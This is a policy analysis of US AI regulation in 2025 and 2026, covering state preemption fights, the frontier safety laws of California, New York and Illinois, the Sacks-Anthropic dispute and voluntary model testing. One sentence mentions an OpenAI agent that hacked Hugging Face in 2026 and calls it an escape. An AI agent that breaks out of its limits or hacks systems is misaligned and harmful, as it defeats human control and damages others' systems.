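Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed that the Commerce Department run a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership in which companies would share information about risks and capabilities. In return they would get help with security threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months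 earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

Lehane said that the plan would help "AI companies of all sizes" and proposed a protected testing scheme for start-ups. The example of SB 1047 undermines this claim, because the bill's cost thresholds were so high that very few start-ups needed protection from it. Lehane also offered preemption to "participating companies". A small firm that lacked the staff to join a federal programme would have gained nothing from that offer.

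Lehane justified the request mainly by pointing to competition with China. He argued that state laws would help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek because the laws are easier to enforce against American companies. DeepSeek's free open-weight model had just shown how narrow the American lead was. Fortune (2025) noted how often the proposals invoked China. Lehane also suggested that friendly countries might ban Chinese-made models from data centres using American technology if the models violate privacy or create security risks. A leading closed developer was thus asking governments to restrict a free rival on security grounds, which is much closer to what Ng and LeCun had warned about than anything in SB 1047. The security concern may still be sound, and Lehane also wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

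Like OpenAI, Google asked for federal preemption, and Just Security identified it as one of the core themes among the submissions. If officials had applied Vance's question evenly, they would have asked whether preemption was for the benefit of the people or the incumbents.

### Altman's second hearing

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate again, almost two years after he asked for a licensing agency. The other witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD; and Michael Intrator, head of the cloud company CoreWeave. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Altman rejected proposals for vetting AI systems before release as "disastrous".

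Accounts differ on what Altman rejected. Lima-Strong describes proposals that would require developers to vet their own systems, which would be odd for OpenAI to oppose, since it already tested its models. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi writes that Altman was objecting to government approval before release. Cruz's account supports the second reading. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said all four witnesses had agreed that a "heavy-handed regulatory approach" would be disastrous. If the second reading is right, Altman was condemning the central feature of his own 2023 plan.

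Altman accepted that there must be "some guardrails" and told Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation based on risk made sense to him. Standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology are far lighter than a licence, but when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the institute needed to set them, Altman said "I don't think we need it", though he thought it could be helpful. The other three witnesses said yes.

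The newsletter guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a new political mood. That would explain his position in 2025, but it also makes his 2023 request look less sincere. Someone who believes the capture argument could say that Altman asked for a licence when it would have protected OpenAI's lead and dropped the idea once it threatened to slow the company down. But OpenAI had more reason to want protection in 2025, when DeepSeek had nearly caught up and Altman told Cruz that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time". A licence that burdened only American firms would not have stopped DeepSeek, so both ambition and fear of competition now gave Altman reason to want lighter rules.

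Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, also had to adapt. In 2024 he had portrayed Big Tech as a partner in the push for regulation, but now the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were helping him argue against it. He addressed the old accusation in one line of his opening statement, saying that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism". By calling their support foolish, he dropped the claim that incumbents benefit from regulation, since supporting rules that crush competitors would be shrewd. He still warned that state legislators threatened "to burden startups, developers and AI users with heavy compliance costs".

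Cruz also cited a precedent, saying that Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. The original moratorium lasted three years, though Congress later extended it. Cruz credited this and other light-touch policies with the American technology boom. The comparison only partly supports a national approach, because the 1998 law blocked particular taxes and left states free to pass other internet laws.

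### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans were already working on something much broader, a clause in that spring's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It made some exceptions, including for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The clause made no distinction by company size, so it would have blocked even a law that applied only to OpenAI and Google. It did not replace the state laws with any federal safety rule.

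Supporters of the ban spoke mainly for smaller firms. At a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May, Thierer (2025) testified for R Street in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed". The hearing record lists statements from opponents, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's advocates Common Sense Media, and Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Open Markets Institute called the ban a "Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs". It had told the House of Lords a year earlier that incumbents might use improbable risks to distract policymakers, so it shared part of the capture argument but still opposed the ban.

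The House passed the bill on 22 May. Senate rules require the provisions of such a bill to concern the federal budget, so Cruz replaced the direct ban with a requirement that states stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted federal broadband money. At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a five-year version that exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses, as long as these did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought the wording still left children and artists exposed to large technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause.

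The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to delete the clause after the deal collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. But some Republicans had opposed the moratorium before the vote, including Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said she had not known about the clause when she voted for the House bill. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to remove it.

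Many of these Republicans distrusted large technology companies as much as Vance did, but their distrust led them to oppose the moratorium instead of safety rules. Hawley's opposition was consistent with his 2023 proposal to let injured people sue AI companies, since a ban on state AI laws would have removed one legal basis for such lawsuits. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a moratorium that companies sought and that went against the public interest would itself be regulatory capture.

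Not all the large firms wanted the ten-year block. Anthropic repeatedly opposed it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The same week, Krishnan criticised an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of trying to use their influence in California to write laws for the whole country.

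Krishnan's basic complaint is sound. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so a rule in a large state can become a national rule that voters elsewhere never approved. But this is an argument about federalism, and it doesn't show whether incumbents stand to gain. It would apply equally to a California law that every AI company opposed.

### The December 2025 order

After Congress refused to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave three reasons for acting against state laws. He argued that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also claimed that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, giving a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, and that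 some states regulate business beyond their borders.

A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order mostly tells federal officials to put pressure on states.

| Who must act | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any to refer to the task force | 90 days |
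| Commerce secretary | Make states with listed laws ineligible for broadband money not spent on building networks, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| All agencies | Consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they do not pass, or agree not to enforce, conflicting laws | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list |
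| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output | 90 days |
| Two White House advisers, one of them Sacks | Draft a law that would override conflicting state laws | None |

The draft law was not to override state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The child safety exception addresses one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The broadband condition, however, brings back a mechanism from the Senate version, which 99 senators had voted to delete.

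By this point the capture argument had shrunk. Of the claims that Ng, Andreessen and LeCun had made, the order keeps only the harm to small firms, in a single phrase about start-ups. It does not accuse incumbents or suggest that anybody exaggerates the dangers of AI. None of its instructions act on the concern for start-ups. Trump did not ask the commerce secretary to identify state laws that burden small companies, or to leave alone those that exempt them. The secretary's list had to include two kinds of law: those that require models to alter truthful output and those that may compel disclosure in ways that violate the Constitution. A disclosure law that binds only the largest developers could therefore be listed, while a costly law that fell mainly on start-ups might not be.

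The public defence of the order also relied on a doubtful picture of state law. According to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, an AI-assisted summary of the signing ceremony, Trump said that companies could not succeed if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". Even SB 1047, the most ambitious state safety bill, required no approval in its final form. In the same summary, Sacks is more careful, saying that more than 1,000 bills were in progress, that more than 100 were already law, and that the administration would challenge only the most onerous. Bills in progress are a poor measure of burden, because most never become law.

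### State laws in 2026

States kept legislating after the order. Trump mentioned Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois at the signing, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2025). By May 2026, Pritzker was promising to sign the strictest state AI safety law yet, SB 315, which the Illinois House had passed unanimously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that the bill combines the disclosure rules that California and New York had adopted with a requirement for outside audits, and covers only the very largest developers.

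In March Trump published a national legislative framework, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a successor to the December order. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a bill that would pause state AI laws in exchange for mandatory federal transparency rules. He appeared to rule out mandatory safety standards and warned that lawmakers were "running out of legislative runway". In June Trump signed an order on voluntary federal testing of advanced models, so the administration was becoming more interested in safety while it continued to argue against state rules.

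Obernolte's offer was already a concession, because the 2025 moratorium would have given states nothing in return. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to safety rules, argued that opponents of regulation had weakened their own position by delaying a federal law. Each new state law raised the minimum that safety advocates would accept, and after Illinois passed its law, that minimum included outside audits. Transformer's main source, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, had campaigned for these state laws and had an interest in making his side sound strong, but the sequence of bills supports his account.

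### Would preemption protect start-ups?

How much preemption helps small firms depends on which state laws Congress or the courts would remove. A law about uses of AI, such as Colorado's, can apply to a start-up that sells hiring software. If ten states each required their own paperwork, at $100,000 a state, a firm would pay $1 million. That is 5 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $20 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $5 billion. Preemption would save both firms the same amount, but it would matter far more to the smaller one. The argument that preemption protects small firms is therefore sound for laws like these, although the cost falls if states copy one another, as Illinois copied California and New York.

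Preempting frontier safety rules has the opposite effect. If a state law exempts small firms, preemption saves only large firms the cost of compliance. The more a law protects small developers, the less they gain from its removal. They could still gain indirectly if the law had discouraged a large developer from publishing open weights that they build on, but a disclosure rule is a much weaker deterrent than the liability in SB 1047.

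A preemption law could block overlapping state rules on small companies while leaving states free to regulate the few developers of frontier models. Neither the House moratorium nor Trump's instructions for the draft law made this distinction. A uniform national standard may still be worth having because it would give large firms one set of rules and keep Americans in one state from living under another state's choices. Neither reason depends on protecting start-ups, so both would hold even if most of the savings went to OpenAI and Google.

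The Illinois bill is a useful test of the start-up defence because it exempted small developers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The duties fell on them and not on their smaller rivals, so the endorsements suggest only that they expected compliance to be cheap, though a believer in the capture argument could take them as proof that incumbents like regulation. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill along with other technology trade groups, even though it exempted the companies the network claimed to protect. The network may have feared that the thresholds would fall later or that audits would spread to smaller firms. Both fears are reasonable, but they concern possible later changes, not the bill's effect on start-ups in 2026.

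## State transparency laws and the dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

The Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in 2026 was the third state transparency law for frontier AI, after California's and New York's. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed the California law. The accusation can be checked against the texts of the three laws, which show which companies must comply, and California's legislative record, which shows who asked for that state's law.

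### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but they do not need permission to train or release a model, and the state does not set an acceptable level of risk.

According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than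 $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| Provision of SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
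|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers or violations | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
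| Publish, follow and yearly review a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The framework, the most demanding item, must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, and the attorney general can sue if it breaks a promise. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to promise little, although anyone can compare a thin framework with a competitor's.

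The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. Transformer reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.002 percent of that revenue. The maximum under SB 1047 would have been at least ten times higher.

The reporting duties are also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An escape like that of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 would probably not qualify. The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

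### Who supported and opposed SB 53

Wiener had eased the bill's requirements as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030. The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The higher threshold helped mid-sized companies, while the lower fines and the loss of audits mostly helped the largest ones.

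Anthropic was the only large developer on the committee's list of registered supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were not listed as supporters or opponents. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Six months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws.

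Most of the objections came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. They objected to how often the bill required reports on internal use, called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations.

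Their first objection was that the bill left out small developers, which they wrote can build "hugely influential and potentially risky models". They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, and the expert group he appointed afterwards had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The objection has merit as safety policy, but a year earlier the "Little Tech" campaign had said it wanted the opposite. If Wiener had accepted the objection, the heavier duties would have applied to start-ups that trained a frontier model. Stigler's theory would predict such a request from established firms, though the California Chamber also represents many small businesses.

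The associations had a better case on open models. They asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted text does not say this. An open developer could be unsure whether it must report an incident involving someone else's modified copy. This is a much smaller problem than the one in SB 1047, because SB 53 requires a report where the earlier bill would have let the attorney general sue over the harm itself. SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing its weights.

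In its letter of support, Anthropic said that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that technical progress would continue whether or not Washington acted. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies. It also said that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without it, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes.

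### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such training, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. Coverage did not depend on revenue. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

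Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The statute as first enacted still had the old thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that it closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

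The revisions to New York's AI safety law helped both large and small firms. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have faced the full set of duties under the June version, but faces only the light ones under the final law. The maximum fines also fell by 90 percent, and the final law omits the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. Companies that wanted strict rules would have had no reason to apply that pressure.

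New York's law has one feature that looks more like Altman's 2023 plan than anything in California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement naming their owners and contacts and pay a share of the cost of a new oversight office. This is registration rather than licensing, because models do not have to pass a test. Start-ups are exempt from both requirements. The office's budget depends on the handful of companies it oversees, which may be a reason to watch it for capture later, though the companies cannot legally withhold the money.

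In Illinois, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described it as building on the other two to create a state-led national standard. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds and adds a yearly audit. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

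| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
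| Maximum fine on large developers | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz funds, opposed the Illinois bill. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI support, endorsed it after it passed, Transformer reported.

### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on the fear of AI in October 2025. Sacks responded on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The post did not name a bill, a clause or a start-up.

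Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder's summary of his defence, Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and it would prefer one federal standard, for which it had already proposed a transparency framework. He thought simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also hoped that modest rules now would prevent a restrictive reaction like the one the nuclear industry had suffered. That last reason is self-interested, but it is a motive to avoid burdens, not to impose them on start-ups.

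Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", according to Nolan. Musk endorsed Sacks with a single word, although a year earlier he had supported SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the one Anthropic was now being criticized for backing.

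On 21 October Amodei published a statement on "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should maximise helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. Quoting Vance was politically shrewd, but hardly anyone disputes that aim, and agreeing with it does not address whether a particular law favours Anthropic.

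Sacks also denied that he was targeting the company. After Bloomberg reported that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". There was some basis for this, as Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration for allowing too many advanced chips to reach China. By then the dispute was more about political loyalty than legislation.

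### Did the laws burden start-ups?

No state had a frontier safety law in force when Sacks posted. SB 53 would not take effect until 2026, and RAISE was awaiting Hochul's signature, so neither could yet have damaged start-ups except by making investors or founders nervous. Sacks may have meant the hundreds of other state AI bills, many of which concern uses such as hiring. Those bills could burden small firms, but he gave no evidence that Anthropic was behind them.

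The frontier laws exempt nearly all start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. A start-up that trains its own model is exempt from all three laws unless it uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs around $100 million. Above that threshold, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a short description of the model and report disasters. None of the three laws sets a fine for a smaller developer that fails to publish or report, though in California an employee could sue the developer for retaliation.

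Some burdens could still reach small firms indirectly. A bank that has read Anthropic's safety framework might demand a similar document from a start-up before buying its software. A large developer that has 72 hours to report an incident might write strict reporting duties into its contracts with the start-ups that use its models. Both are plausible, but a small firm can negotiate these ordinary commercial demands, and Anthropic or Google could impose them without any state law.

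The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is stronger in principle than in this case. Two law firms disagreed about the Illinois act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that it adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. The texts mostly support the second description. The thresholds are identical, the definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. Most of the remaining differences, such as audits and registration, affect only large developers.

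One difference in wording could matter to a small firm, however. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois leaves out that phrase, and its definition of a frontier model counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's very large open-weight model might therefore wonder whether it counts as a frontier developer in Illinois. It probably does not, because the definition seems to concern computation that the developer itself supplies. Even if it does, it would have only the light duties. But the start-up may have to pay a lawyer to find out, and critics of state-by-state regulation warn about this sort of cost.

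The laws could also reach more small firms over time. SB 1047 had both a dollar threshold and a FLOP threshold, but the newer laws have only a FLOP threshold. If computation became ten times cheaper, a $100 million training run would cost $10 million, and many more start-ups could afford one. They would enter the light tier first. In SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that their models may become dangerous and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. Start-ups have a fair reason to watch those recommendations, but this would justify a firm exemption for small companies more readily than a veto.

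### Did Anthropic write the bills?

The public record does not support the claim that Anthropic originated SB 53. The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047, about which Anthropic was lukewarm. Wiener based SB 53 partly on the June 2025 report by Newsom's expert group. Anthropic's letter describes features of the bill as Wiener amended it in September, eight months after he introduced it. The Secure AI Project also backed the laws in New York and Illinois. If any one organisation was "principally responsible", the Secure AI Project is a stronger candidate than Anthropic.

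Anthropic may have advised legislators privately, as companies often do, and a committee's list of supporters would not show this. Its influence is easier to see in the law itself. The legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic's policy was one of the models for that practice. Yandle would see this as a warning sign, because a company gains when the law requires everyone to do what it already does.

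Anthropic's gain from the bill would come at the expense of other large companies. In its letter, Anthropic said the bill would create "a level playing field", meaning that a rival with comparable models could no longer save money or time by disclosing less. This is the raising-rivals'-costs strategy of Salop and Scheffman, applied to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill could also be good policy, since competition tends to push companies to cut back on voluntary practices that cost money. Sacks complained on behalf of start-ups, but the companies with grounds for complaint were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

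Krishnan's complaint about California's influence on the rest of the country has more support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. New York and Illinois followed it. Anthropic helped preserve the states' ability to pass such laws by opposing the federal moratorium. If this is what Sacks meant by responsibility for state regulation, the charge is partly true, but it applies equally to the Republican governors and senators who opposed the moratorium.

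## Model testing and access restrictions, January to August 2026

The state laws of 2025 dealt with what leading developers must publish. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and officials in Washington began arguing about who should decide when such a model goes on sale.

### Mythos and the White House

Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies that defend important software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) who tested Mythos were reportedly impressed, and by the start of May the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more companies access. The government's reaction makes it harder to argue that Anthropic restricted access as marketing, to advertise the model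 as too powerful to sell.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials feared the wrong people would gain access to the model's abilities and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. They had no specific legal authority to block a release and no threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

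Licensing by request did not favour the company that Sacks had accused of regulatory capture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but officials did not scrutinise the expansion of OpenAI's access programme in the same way (Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

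Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent privately complained within the administration that work on AI policy was too slow, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Bessent had told the Wall Street Journal that somebody could use AI and biological data to produce something "10 times worse than Covid". Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

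Politico identified three camps. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) places Sacks in the first, which wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China. The second feared that criminals or China would exploit AI. The Daily Beast reported that Wiles and Bessent stood between the two and wanted companies to keep the government informed voluntarily.

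On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order close to the middle position. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to begin, when some invited executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare.

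Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump in the preceding day. Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March, had reportedly told officials earlier in the week that he would not oppose the plan. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary review would work as de facto licensing and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. One source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

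The two companies with the strongest hacking models did favour the order, as the capture argument predicts. But it was voluntary, and it could have delayed their own releases by three months. Those who stopped it included the heads of xAI and Meta, both large rivals. Musk and Zuckerberg may have feared that the review would be compulsory by the time their own models qualified for it. Even so, private calls from company owners that delay a public rule look more like capture in the wider sense than anything Anthropic or OpenAI did to promote the draft.

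Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters published on 22 May, 79 percent favoured government testing, and 87 percent wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, commissioned the poll, so its wording deserves some suspicion.

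### What the June order requires

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period officials had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

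- ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can secure important systems.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) contrasted the month of access with the 90 days in the earlier draft. The two periods aren't quite comparable, because the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, possibly well before the public does.

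The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This answers Sacks's first objection but can't answer his second, because a later president could sign a different order.

Small developers lose nothing under a voluntary scheme. The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how much computation went into it, so a small company would approach it only by building one of the world's best hacking models. If the order gives incumbents an advantage, it is through the choice of trusted partners, who get the strongest security tools early. The order sets no rules for that choice, so a developer that helps make it could steer the tools to its own customers.

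### Amodei's proposal

On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed, Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that Anthropic had until then supported transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Mythos had changed his mind, and he wrote, "It is time to go beyond transparency".

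Amodei compared frontier models to airliners, which the US Federal Aviation Administration will not let fly without testing. He proposed requiring models above a compute threshold to be tested by a qualified outside body in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks in those areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Altman had proposed much the same rules to the Senate in 2023, before changing his position.

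The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less strict than the comparison with airliners suggests. It includes a range of enforcement options, and Anthropic says policymakers could start with a lighter one. Under that option, the agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, and it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore release a model before facing any challenge, which is not how airliners are regulated.

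Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. That would exempt nearly every start-up. But the compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the spending test is new. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget has at most light duties in California but would have all of the duties in Anthropic's framework.

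Such firms exist or soon could. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the AI researcher David Silver, had just launched with $1.1 billion of seed funding. When Anthropic lobbied states for tougher rules, its head of state relations told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could meet it.

Most of the proposed duties match what Anthropic already does, but others would bind it in new ways. Evaluators could publish criticism without the company's approval, and fines would rise with worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wrote that compliance should not make a company immune from lawsuits, and that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strict. OpenAI had asked the White House for roughly the opposite in March 2025. A company that only wanted to burden others would not need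 to give up protection from lawsuits and state laws.

### Could an open-weight developer comply?

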